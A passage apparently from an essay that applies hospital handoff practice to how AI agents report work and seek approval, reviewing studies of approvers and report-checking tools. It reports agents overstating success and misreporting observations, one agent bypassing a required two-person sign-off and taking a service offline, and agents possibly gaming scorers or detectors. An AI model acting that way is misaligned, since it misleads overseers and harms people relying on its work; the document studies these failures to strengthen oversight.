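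A complete plan names the likely trouble, the sign that it has begun, and the action to take. In the day resident's plan, the trouble is that the patient's lungs are getting worse despite treatment, the sign is a saturation under 90%, and the action is the call. UMass Chan Medical School's *How to Sign-out & How to Document* (2024) presents the plan as a sentence for the resident to complete: "If this happens, then…." The slides also recommend listing treatments that have or haven't worked and the people to notify. A receiver who is inexperienced or doesn't know the patient should get more detail.

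The plan should also fit the patient. Core IM's *Handoffs*, a 2024 podcast episode for trainee physicians, compares two patients who might have chest pain overnight. One has a narrowed main coronary artery and is waiting for an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) the next day. If this patient has pain, the night physician should examine them, repeat the heart tests and turn the nitroglycerin drip up to its maximum. If the pain persists, the physician should call a cardiologist about an emergency procedure. The other patient has a normal angiogram and severe anxiety. If this patient's pain feels the same as before, the physician doesn't need to visit and can try an antacid or an anxiety drug.

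"Chest pain: repeat the heart tests" would be a reasonable plan for many patients, but it would delay help for the first patient and waste time on the second. The hosts urge trainees to "think beyond the chatbot version of your contingency plans."

### How often clinicians include a plan

In the nine-hospital study, contingency plans became significantly more frequent in spoken handoffs at seven hospitals and in written ones at all nine. A statement that no trouble was expected counted as a plan. Starmer's research nurses recorded only whether a handoff included a plan, so "call me if she gets worse" would probably have counted.

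Other hospitals that use I-PASS report different rates of contingency planning. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handoff sessions for hospitalized children. The most common lapse, in 12 sessions, was a lack of contingency planning. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, found contingency plans in 87% of handoffs, and in 93% after they retrained the residents. The plan was the most frequent part of the format, compared with 13% for illness severity. Observers may have differed in what they accepted as a plan.

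### Whether the plans covered what happened

A few small studies have compared handoffs with what happened overnight. Of these, *Effectiveness of Written Hospitalist Sign-outs in Answering Overnight Inquiries* (Fogerty, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2013) covers the handoffs most like an agent's report, because the receivers usually had only a document. At Yale–New Haven Hospital, the day team typically left about two hours before the night physicians arrived, so the two rarely spoke. Over six days, 15 night physicians recorded 124 inquiries about patients, mostly from nurses. For 119 of these, they also judged whether the day team had predicted the inquiry and, if not, whether it could have.

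| Overnight inquiry | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The day team predicted it | 17 | 14% |
| The day team could have predicted it but didn't | 47 | 39% |
| The day team could not have predicted it | 55 | 46% |

If the day team had predicted everything it could, its plans would have covered 54% of the inquiries instead of 14%, but the night physicians would still have handled almost half without a plan. The 54% may also be too high, because the physicians judged predictability afterwards, and problems seem more predictable once they have happened.

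Many of the handoff documents had no plan. The article reports that 72% contained neither advice about what might happen nor a task for the night, but that percentage is based on all 96 patients, and the researchers obtained documents for only 68. If they counted the 28 missing documents as empty, the share among the documents they obtained is about 60%.

The study provides hardly any evidence on whether plans helped. When physicians consulted the document, it was enough to answer the inquiry 30% of the time. Documents with two or more pieces of advice or tasks were enough 60% of the time, but that figure is based on only about five inquiries. Documents with one such item did worse than those with none (14% against 34%). When the researchers analyzed several factors together, none was statistically significant.

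For *Assessment of internal medicine trainee sign-out quality and utilization habits* (Fogerty, Rizzo and Horwitz, 2013), 21 interns (first-year residents) at two hospitals recorded 167 overnight inquiries. The day teams had anticipated 47% of them. The share was significantly lower in March than in the previous summer, when the interns were new. This is surprising, because residents interviewed for *Content counts, but context makes the difference in developing expertise* said they got better at anticipating problems with clinical experience and explicit feedback on their handoffs. Perhaps the interns in March knew more about what could go wrong but took less trouble to write it down.

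*Adequacy of information transferred at resident sign-out* (Borowitz, Waggoner-Fountain and colleagues, 2008) used 158 surveys, each completed right after a night on call, to ask residents on a children's ward in Virginia whether the handoff had prepared them for the night. On 49 nights, something happened that the resident wasn't adequately prepared for. In 33 of these cases, the resident had lacked helpful information about a situation the day team could have anticipated and discussed. These nights were not significantly busier than the others.

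Even when a plan exists, the receiver may not read it. In *Nighttime Clinical Encounters* (Hanson, Leykum and colleagues, 2015), 90% of surveyed residents in San Antonio said that handoffs frequently or always included conditional statements. But when interns at the same hospitals recorded 289 overnight calls, they had used the written handoff in only 28% of them, relying mostly on the nurse or the patient's chart. In *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, one physician complained that night staff had to go looking for the handoff and often didn't do what it recommended.

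This evidence is thin because the studies are small, rely on the night staff's reports, and don't show that patients with a contingency plan did better than similar patients without one. They do suggest that clinicians leave out many of the problems they could foresee, which a required field might partly correct. For problems the plan doesn't cover, the night staff at least need to know whom to call, and Hanson and colleagues suggest including this in the handoff.

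### A plan for an agent's work

An agent's change may work in testing and then fail in use. Like a resident, the agent can say what might go wrong, what sign to look for and what to do about it, but it should also explain how to undo the change. People can often reverse a software change completely, which is rarely possible with a treatment. Applying the clinical field to agents is an inference from hospital practice, not from a trial.

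Suppose an agent has prepared a new version of an online shop's checkout and asks the approver to let it go live at 14:00. A good plan might read:

- Likely trouble: "Card payments may fail, because the new version connects to the bank in a different way."
- Sign: "More than 2% of payments fail over ten minutes. The usual rate is 0.5%."
- Who watches: "The monitoring system, which alerts the engineer on call. The agent will not be running after 14:30."
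- Action: "Run the rollback script, which restores the old version in about four minutes. It worked on the test server at 11:20 today."
- Do not: "Restart the payment queue. This could charge some customers twice."
- Deadline for undoing the change: "02:00 tonight, when a cleanup job deletes data that the old version needs."
- Cannot be undone: "At 14:05, the new version emails 12,000 customers about the new checkout."
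- Any other trouble: "The engineer on call can close the checkout from the admin page."

The warning about the payment queue is modeled on a practice in San Antonio, where some medical residents hand over a "do not do" list. The list may be easy to overlook, since 43% of the residents Hanson and colleagues surveyed reported giving one frequently or always, but only 21% reported receiving one that often.

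An empty plan for the same deployment would be "Monitor the deployment closely and roll back if any issues arise." This would suit almost any deployment. It specifies no warning sign or deadline, and the approver might assume the agent will do the monitoring. Yet it indicates what to do if something goes wrong, so it would probably have counted as a contingency plan in the nine-hospital study. Software that checked only for text in the field would also accept it.

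Sometimes "no trouble expected" is a good entry, for example when an agent has corrected the spelling on a help page. But the approver can't use the log to disprove it, as they could a false "none" under pending items, because the trouble would come later. So the agent should still state how to undo the change, which takes one line for a help page.

Writing the plan may also improve the work. Hanson and colleagues argue that contingency statements help the day team's own reasoning by making possible complications explicit. If an agent realizes that card payments may fail, it might be able to test the connection to the bank before it asks for approval. It should then report the result instead of leaving the problem to the engineer on call.

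### Whether someone can carry out the plan

Core IM advises residents to consider whether the night team could do what they recommend. If a patient may be bleeding, for example, a resident who asks for a repeat blood count should make sure that consent, blood typing and an IV line are already in place. Otherwise the night physician may learn that the patient needs blood and be unable to give it quickly.

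A rollback can fail for similar reasons. The engineer on call may not have permission to run the script, or the backup may be incomplete. So an agent should test the rollback where this is safe and report when it did so and what happened. If the agent hasn't tested the rollback, it should write "not tested."

An agent could also falsely report that a rollback worked, much as agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they never opened. The approver can check the log to see whether the script ran, but a successful run on a test server doesn't guarantee that the rollback will work on the real one.

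Plans also go out of date. Core IM warns that old information can be as dangerous as missing information, and that the most important update is sometimes to delete advice about a resolved problem. If a colleague releases another change at 16:00, the agent's rollback script might remove that change too. Whoever makes the later change should then revise or withdraw the plan.

### When the plan matters most

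A night physician often has to act without the day team. Interns in San Antonio discussed only 6% of clinical calls with a supervisor, even though a resident and a senior physician were there overnight. An approver is often in a better position, because they can ask the agent what a strange result means, and it can search the code and the log for an answer. If the work is a proposed, unreleased patch, the approver can send it back, so a long contingency plan would mostly waste their reading time.

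The plan matters much more when the action takes effect after approval. If payments start failing at 01:00, the alert goes to an engineer who may never have seen the agent's report. The engineer could start a new agent session to investigate, but the shop would lose sales in the meantime, and the chance to roll back would end in an hour. The plan should therefore appear in the alert itself, so that the engineer doesn't have to search for it as the night staff did in the hospital pilot.

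A contingency plan for an irreversible action can only limit the damage. The shop could send its 12,000 customers a correction, and the approver needs to know before approving the deployment that it couldn't take back the first email. Better still, the agent could ask for separate approval of the email, or send it to 100 customers first.

The approval rule from the discussion of uncertainty shows how much a rollback can be worth. There, sound work was worth 1, flawed work cost 2, and an approver who couldn't check the work needed it to be at least 67% likely to be sound. Now suppose that a rollback reduces the cost of flawed work to 0.2, provided that someone notices the flaw in time. If the probability of noticing is *q*, the expected cost of flawed work is

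*C* = 0.2*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.9, the cost is 0.38, and the approver should accept work that is more than about 28% likely to be sound. With *q* = 0.5, the cost is 1.10 and the threshold rises to 52%. The same script is worth much less when nobody is watching for the sign, so an agent that describes the rollback in detail but omits the sign and the watcher leaves out much of what makes the rollback useful.

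A false claim about a rollback can be worse than no claim. Suppose the work is 35% likely to be sound, and the agent reports a working rollback with *q* = 0.9. Approval then appears to be worth 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.38, or about 0.10, but it is actually worth −0.95 if the rollback doesn't work. When a mistake would do serious harm, an approver should treat a change with an untested rollback as permanent.

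## Confirmation by the person who receives the report

The engineer on call may misread even a well-written contingency plan from an agent and restart the payment queue. The last step of I-PASS, also called a readback, is meant to catch such misunderstandings. The receiver restates the handoff, and the sender corrects any errors. Without this step, neither resident would have noticed that the night resident had the wrong time for the pneumonia patient's blood gas test.

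An agent can fill in the fields for pending items, uncertainty and contingency plans by itself, but only the approver can show that they have understood the entries.

In the nine-hospital study's recordings, which covered 2,281 patients, research nurses counted a readback if the receiver did all or most of it and needed at most a small correction. Readbacks became significantly more common at all nine hospitals. Illness severity was the only other part of the spoken handoff that improved at every hospital. The nurses knew which recordings were made after the program, so they may have judged those more generously.

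It is unclear how much readback contributed to the fall in medical errors, since it also increased at the three hospitals where errors did not clearly fall.

### Why senders need a readback

Senders are poor judges of whether they have been understood. *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) reports on 52 post-handoff interviews with pediatric interns at the University of Chicago, covering 72 patients. Outgoing interns predicted what their colleagues would list as the important information about each patient, and why it mattered. The incoming interns then gave their own lists.

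The most important piece of information was not communicated 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had been. The outgoing and incoming interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, yet both rated the handoffs highly. This happened under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns talked in a room set aside for handoffs, and more experienced physicians supervised them.

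The 60% figure probably overstates how much information the incoming interns missed, because an intern who heard about a drug but considered something else more important would have counted as a failure. But a readback could also reveal a disagreement about what matters most, which is worth discovering before the sender goes home.

Chang and colleagues report that 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what might happen got across, but only 38% of items that were simply things to know. "Look up the CT by 20:00" is therefore more likely to get across than "a clot remains possible." So an approver may most need to read back the uncertainties in an agent's report. The agent can also attach an action to a doubt, as in the double-charging example, where one bank transfer on the practice server would show whether the fix worked.

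Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to egocentric thinking, which leads speakers to overestimate how much the listener has understood. Agents may not have the same bias, but they could easily cause the same problem. After a hundred steps, an agent may refer to a file or an error code that the approver has never seen, and it can't see whether the approver looks confused.

### The successor and the approver

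A night resident who misunderstands a handoff often finds out within hours. The resident has to do the blood test, answer the nurse's questions and look after the patient until morning, so they have good reason to ask about anything unclear.

An approver may click "allow" and move on to the next request, so someone else may be the first to notice that the agent's action went wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analyzes 695 documented incidents, some of which harmed people who had never used the agent. An Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Careless approval wasn't the cause, because the agent had bypassed a required sign-off by two people, but the customers who lost the service had no part in supervising it.

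Some approvers are more like a clinician who takes over a patient's care. A developer who will maintain the agent's code for years, for example, has to deal with the consequences of accepting it. An approver who handles requests for a whole department may never learn how any of them turned out, so they have less reason to ask questions and less chance to learn which ones they should have asked.

### How people answer permission prompts

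Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. The high rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more opinions about how to do the work than about individual commands.

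The second article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

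*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, identifies user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

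Fewer prompts might not be enough to make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

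For a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions automatically and left ten for the participants to decide. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but approved 46% of the actions outside the task. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter much. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind.

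A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly requiring the agent to check with them. They approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that came up for a decision. All three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that an approver is reviewing requests well.

### What a better prompt changes

Approvers sometimes make mistakes because the approval request leaves out the fact they need. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only." The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the approval request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

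The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
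| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last version showed the user's original instruction at the top. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It left out whether sending it would break the instruction, so the approver still had to decide that.

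Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two rows show the effect of organizing the same facts better, which is closer to what a handoff format does. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the organized version and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organized version, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Participants were also about five seconds faster with the organized version, so it probably did no harm.

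### How people check finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the agent's code was correct. In others, it had either an obvious defect that made the provided checks fail or a silent defect that broke a written requirement but let the code pass the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

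They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for it.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

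After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the participants how their solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects the participants resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise, but feedback is also a plausible cause, and an approver who never sees the results doesn't get that feedback.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a format closer to a report with required fields. Twelve people at a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. For every answer, they saw the agent's steps, screenshots and final summary. For half of the answers, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

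The additional lists hardly affected accuracy. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly without them and 37 of 48 with them (calculated from the reported percentages). When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the lists instead of 271. But when they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the lists and 3.6 without them. The study was small, so all these differences are uncertain.

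The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence, because if the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met, the list marked it as met. By contrast, the statements on Hossain's screen described what the agent had done, not what it said it had done, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the log. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a neat list based only on the agent's own account can make the agent's mistakes more convincing.

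People may check even less outside the laboratory. Participants in *Overseeing Agents* had about five minutes per answer and no other tasks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

### Three substitutes for a readback

None of these researchers tested a readback by an approver, so the evidence for any substitute is indirect. The checkout deployment, with its email to 12,000 customers, illustrates how three substitutes might work.

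The approver could be required to type a sentence stating what they are approving. "Replace the checkout at 14:00 and email 12,000 customers" would show that they understood the main points. If they wrote only "Update the checkout," the agent could reply that approval would also send an email that nobody can take back. This is the closest substitute for synthesis by receiver because the approver has to put the request in their own words and the agent can correct them.

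The best argument for having approvers write a sentence describing the action is that people often approve requests they don't understand. With the short description in Hossain's study, comprehension was only 57%. But it is unknown whether writing a sentence would improve decisions, and an approver in a hurry could paste one from the report. The agent may also misjudge the sentence if it has misunderstood the action. Typing 15 words would probably take 20 to 30 seconds, on top of the time to read the request. That is about three times as long as Yan's participants spent on a whole decision.

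It would be quicker to have the approver answer a question about the report, such as "When will it become impossible to restore the old version?" Choosing among three answers might take ten seconds. Such a question is a cognitive forcing function, the term researchers use for a device that makes people think before they accept an AI system's advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing these functions as a remedy for false confidence in agents' work.

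However, one question covers very little of a report. Suppose a report has six important items and the approver has misunderstood one. A question about a randomly chosen item, with three possible answers, would expose the misunderstanding only one time in nine if the approver guesses (1/6 × 2/3). So the question should be about the item where a misunderstanding would do the most harm. Handoffs in Chang's study conveyed tasks fairly well, so a question about a doubt may be more useful than one about a pending task. The agent shouldn't be the only one to choose the question, because it could avoid asking about the weakest part of its work.

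The approver could also question the agent, as a receiver does in I-PASS. Some questions in NASA's shift changes served to detect errors, and three of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study asked for a way to question the agent. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask about it. Dissanayake's participants could question the agent at any time and still missed most of the silent defects.

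An agent may also talk the approver into a bad decision. Partly for this reason, Anthropic doesn't let its automated check read the agent's own messages. When the check could read those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, it did worse on a set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic thinks the longer text may also have made the task harder. People might react differently, but it seems safer for an approver to ask for evidence, such as the last run of the rollback script, than to ask whether the agent is sure the rollback works.

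Nobody has measured how long such questions take. A single answer might take a minute if the agent has to search its log, and a thorough conversation could take as long as a review. Typing a sentence seems best suited to irreversible actions, while a question may be enough for a final report with important pending items. The approver should be able to question the agent in either case.

### Whether approvers would skim a longer form

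Handoffs in the nine-hospital study took no longer with I-PASS, even though readbacks became more common, and residents didn't spend significantly more time writing the handoff document. These results address a worry hospitals had about I-PASS, which is similar to the objection that busy people will skim or click through required fields and confirmations.

This finding may not apply to agents. A format can replace some of a resident's rambling, whereas a new field in a written report may only add text. A conversation is also harder to skim, since the other person is there and expects an answer. Both residents had practiced the format. A recorded session covered about 11 patients on average, which would take about half an hour, while Anthropic estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

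In Hossain's study, the median decision took twice as long with the organized screen as with the short description, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. But they approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests, so they can't all have been skimming. However, they had only 12 decisions to make and knew they were in a study.

Half the requests in that study were unsafe, which makes careful reading look more worthwhile than it usually is. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the organized screen would prevent one unsafe approval in about 325 requests. Over those requests, the approver would spend roughly 90 more minutes reading and refuse about 19 more harmless requests. That is a small burden if the unsafe request would have sent a company's invoices to the wrong people, but far too large if it would have changed a scratch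 file. If the extra work led people to turn on automatic approval, they would lose the protection altogether.

Confirmations should therefore be rare. At thirty seconds each, confirming 100 requests a day takes 50 minutes, while confirming only the three that matter most takes a minute and a half. Reversibility is a reasonable basis for choosing them, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone. Anthropic now leaves most decisions in its coding agent to an automated check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

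Approvers could start confirming out of habit even if they are rarely asked to confirm. A developer could test for this by occasionally showing them a prompt with a deliberate mistake, as Anthropic did with its testers, and making sure that approving it has no effect. This would also give approvers some of the feedback that a night resident gets from the patient.

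## Filling and checking the fields from the agent's log

Software can compare a report with a log of a hundred steps, which an approver who spends half a minute on the report can't do. Clinicians can't check a handoff this way, because much of what a day resident knows about a patient isn't recorded.

Agents and clinicians may also leave things out for different reasons. Clinicians mostly forget, run out of time, or assume that the receiver already knows. An agent may omit failures because it learned in training that reports of success earn higher scores. If so, requiring a field won't be enough to make its report honest, and someone or something has to check the entries.

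### Memory, haste and training

Bishop and colleagues review research on why people hand over incomplete information. Interruptions and multitasking make people lose track of less prominent tasks, and they have to guess what the receiver already knows. In the paper's own experiment, students wrote handoff reports after playing a computer game for ten minutes. They often misremembered names, places and tasks, though they had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

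The training explanation for agents is a hypothesis, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an earlier study by Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favor working code and responses that sound complete because the honesty of a report is harder to measure. If a language model scores an agent's work during training and reads the report but not the log, a report that ends with "all tests pass" may score better whether or not the agent ran the tests. Training will then make such endings more common.

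Some evidence suggests that training can have this effect, though it doesn't come from coding agents' reports. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant called SALMON began adding notes that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers introduced a rule against this. But in another test of judges, a persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although more elaborate tricks worked.

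OpenAI's confession training suggests that rewards can make a model more candid, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary rewards had made the model less candid. An agent whose reward depended only on hidden tests would get no extra reward for a flattering report.

Simple mistakes could also explain many false claims. An agent that misreads its own code may sincerely report that the code works. If mistakes were the whole explanation, one might expect agents to understate their success about as often as they overstate it. Yang's classification of false claims has no category for understatement, but that may be because it is based on claims that users had challenged, and few users challenge an agent for understating its success.

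Yang and colleagues suggest a direct test: training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks the same. The cause remains unsettled until someone runs that test, but a developer can still check reports without knowing the cause.

### False claims in coding agents' reports

Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session where they could, then excluded some, which left 435. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim and 100 contained two or more. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

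To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, the researchers classified 339 claims from a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
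| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio function for a silent player without isolating the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They may differ from the shares among all false claims because users don't notice every problem and agents don't admit every one.

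Many of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had not put the changes in the existing pull request (a proposal to merge code), where the user wanted them. If its report had included a field for checks, "225 tests passed" would have been true, but the approver also needed to know that the pull request hadn't changed.

Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues recommend that such a report give the test's result and conditions, and list startup in the real program as unchecked. This puts the missing check in the field for pending items, where an approver would see it.

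Once a user had challenged a claim, the median case took three further messages from the user and less than six minutes of the agent's working time. So these problems often took fairly little work to deal with once someone had noticed them, though this might not be true of an agent that had emailed customers.

### A detector that compares claims with the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the log. It works as follows:

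1. It receives the whole report and the part of the log that precedes it. It doesn't see whether the user later complained.
2. It picks out the claims that the log could support or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the log, using the four categories as a guide. For a claim of success, for example, it considers whether the agent covered all the required work.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant evidence and its reasons.

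In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll," which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code in the log used a "Load more" button instead, and FaithDetector flagged the claim.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with a baseline that used the same model and could search the same log. They gave the baseline no categories and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, using their own annotations as the correct answers.

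For each method, they calculated precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that it flagged). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector had a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.870 for unfaithful claims, which gives an F1 of 0.889. Its F1 for faithful claims was 0.972. Its macro-F1, the average of these two F1 scores, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9.7 to 15.5 percentage points.

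The two methods differed more in how well they found unfaithful claims than their macro-F1 scores indicate. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

About 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those that FaithDetector didn't flag, so an approver could rely considerably more on the unflagged claims. There was roughly one false alarm for every ten reports. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that an installation command created a certain file. The command normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

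FaithDetector may do worse in practice than in these tests. The same team annotated the reports and built the detector, so the annotations and the detector could share the same mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. They also excluded claims that the log couldn't settle, which are among the hardest for an approver. The baseline was a single short question, and a more careful prompt might have closed some of the gap between it and FaithDetector. Nobody has yet tested whether approvers make better decisions with the detector.

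A developer could also use the detector's results to train the agent, but an agent that loses points only for false claims can avoid the penalty by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing any scoring method on three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate one should get the best score for reporting. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to write false claims that the detector misses.

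### Reconciling a report with system records

FaithDetector checks a report after the agent has written it. Bishop and colleagues instead had software combine a person's account with system records to produce a new report. Thirteen students played a game in which they looked after five "patients" in different rooms, fetching medicines and carrying messages. Halfway through, they did an unrelated memory task. The game stopped after ten minutes, with at least one task unfinished for every patient, and each student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor.

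The game's log recorded movements, deliveries and the start of each conversation, but deliberately left out what the characters said. Only the student could report that a patient had asked for a message. The software combined the two accounts in five steps:

1. Fixed rules turned the log into simple facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1."
2. A language model rewrote the student's report in the same form, and fixed rules turned each sentence into a fact.
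3. The software matched the two sets, with the model's help for vague references such as "someone to the north." It marked each fact from the report as confirmed, new or conflicting. If the accounts conflicted, it kept both versions.
4. It removed facts that later events had made obsolete. If Lily needed a medicine and later received it, the need disappeared.
5. It arranged the remaining facts by room and person, and the model wrote them up as a report.

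The fourth step would be useful for agents because a test result may no longer apply if the agent later edits the code the test covers. Software could mark that test as out of date and list it as pending.

The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor. A report that gave a patient's exact room earned full credit. For a vaguer description, the share of the credit was

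*P* = 1 − *n*/*N*

where *N* is the number of rooms the successor would otherwise search and *n* is the number that fit the description. If "in the west hall" fit two rooms out of five, the report would earn 60% of the credit. False statements incurred a separate misinformation cost, based on the searching or other effort they would waste.

The reconciled reports saved a median of 548.64 cost units, compared with 158.87 for the students' own reports. They also saved significantly more than reports based on the log alone. The misinformation costs, where lower is better, were as follows:

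| Report | Median misinformation cost |
|---|---:|
| Log alone | 0 |
| Log and student's report, reconciled | 45.67 |
| Student's own report | 135.67 |
| Log and student's report, summarized directly by the model | 180.00 |

The direct summary used the same sources and language model as the reconciled report, and saved about as much searching. But it repeated the students' mistakes and added many claims that were in neither source. Most of the misinformation in the reconciled reports came from statements in the students' accounts that couldn't be disproved from the log.

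This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini, the older and smaller model used in the main experiment, with a better model, GPT-5.6-terra. The direct summary then saved more searching than any other report, with no more misinformation. A combined penalty adds three times the misinformation penalty to the searching left to do. Its median was 203 for the direct summary and 233 for the reconciled report. In the article's discussion, the researchers nevertheless describe this comparison as untested.

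With current models, then, transparency is a stronger reason for reconciliation than accuracy. The software records whether each fact came from the log, the person or both, although the finished reports in this study didn't show this. Bishop and colleagues suggest splitting the report into checked facts and the sender's unverified observations. They tested no recipients, so it is unknown whether this would help a successor or an approver.

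An agent's log alone should fill more of the fields than the log did in the game, since it normally includes the results of tool calls. The agent's own account would then mainly add reasons, doubts and expectations, which are also the hardest parts to correct from the log.

### Clinical handoffs drafted by language models

Hospitals have begun to test language models on handoffs between clinicians, but earlier handoff software was mostly simpler. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues, covered 53 studies published between 2010 and January 2024. Most tested electronic checklists or electronic versions of formats such as I-PASS. Five tested tools that filled in handoffs automatically, and none reported a successful use of AI in clinical practice.

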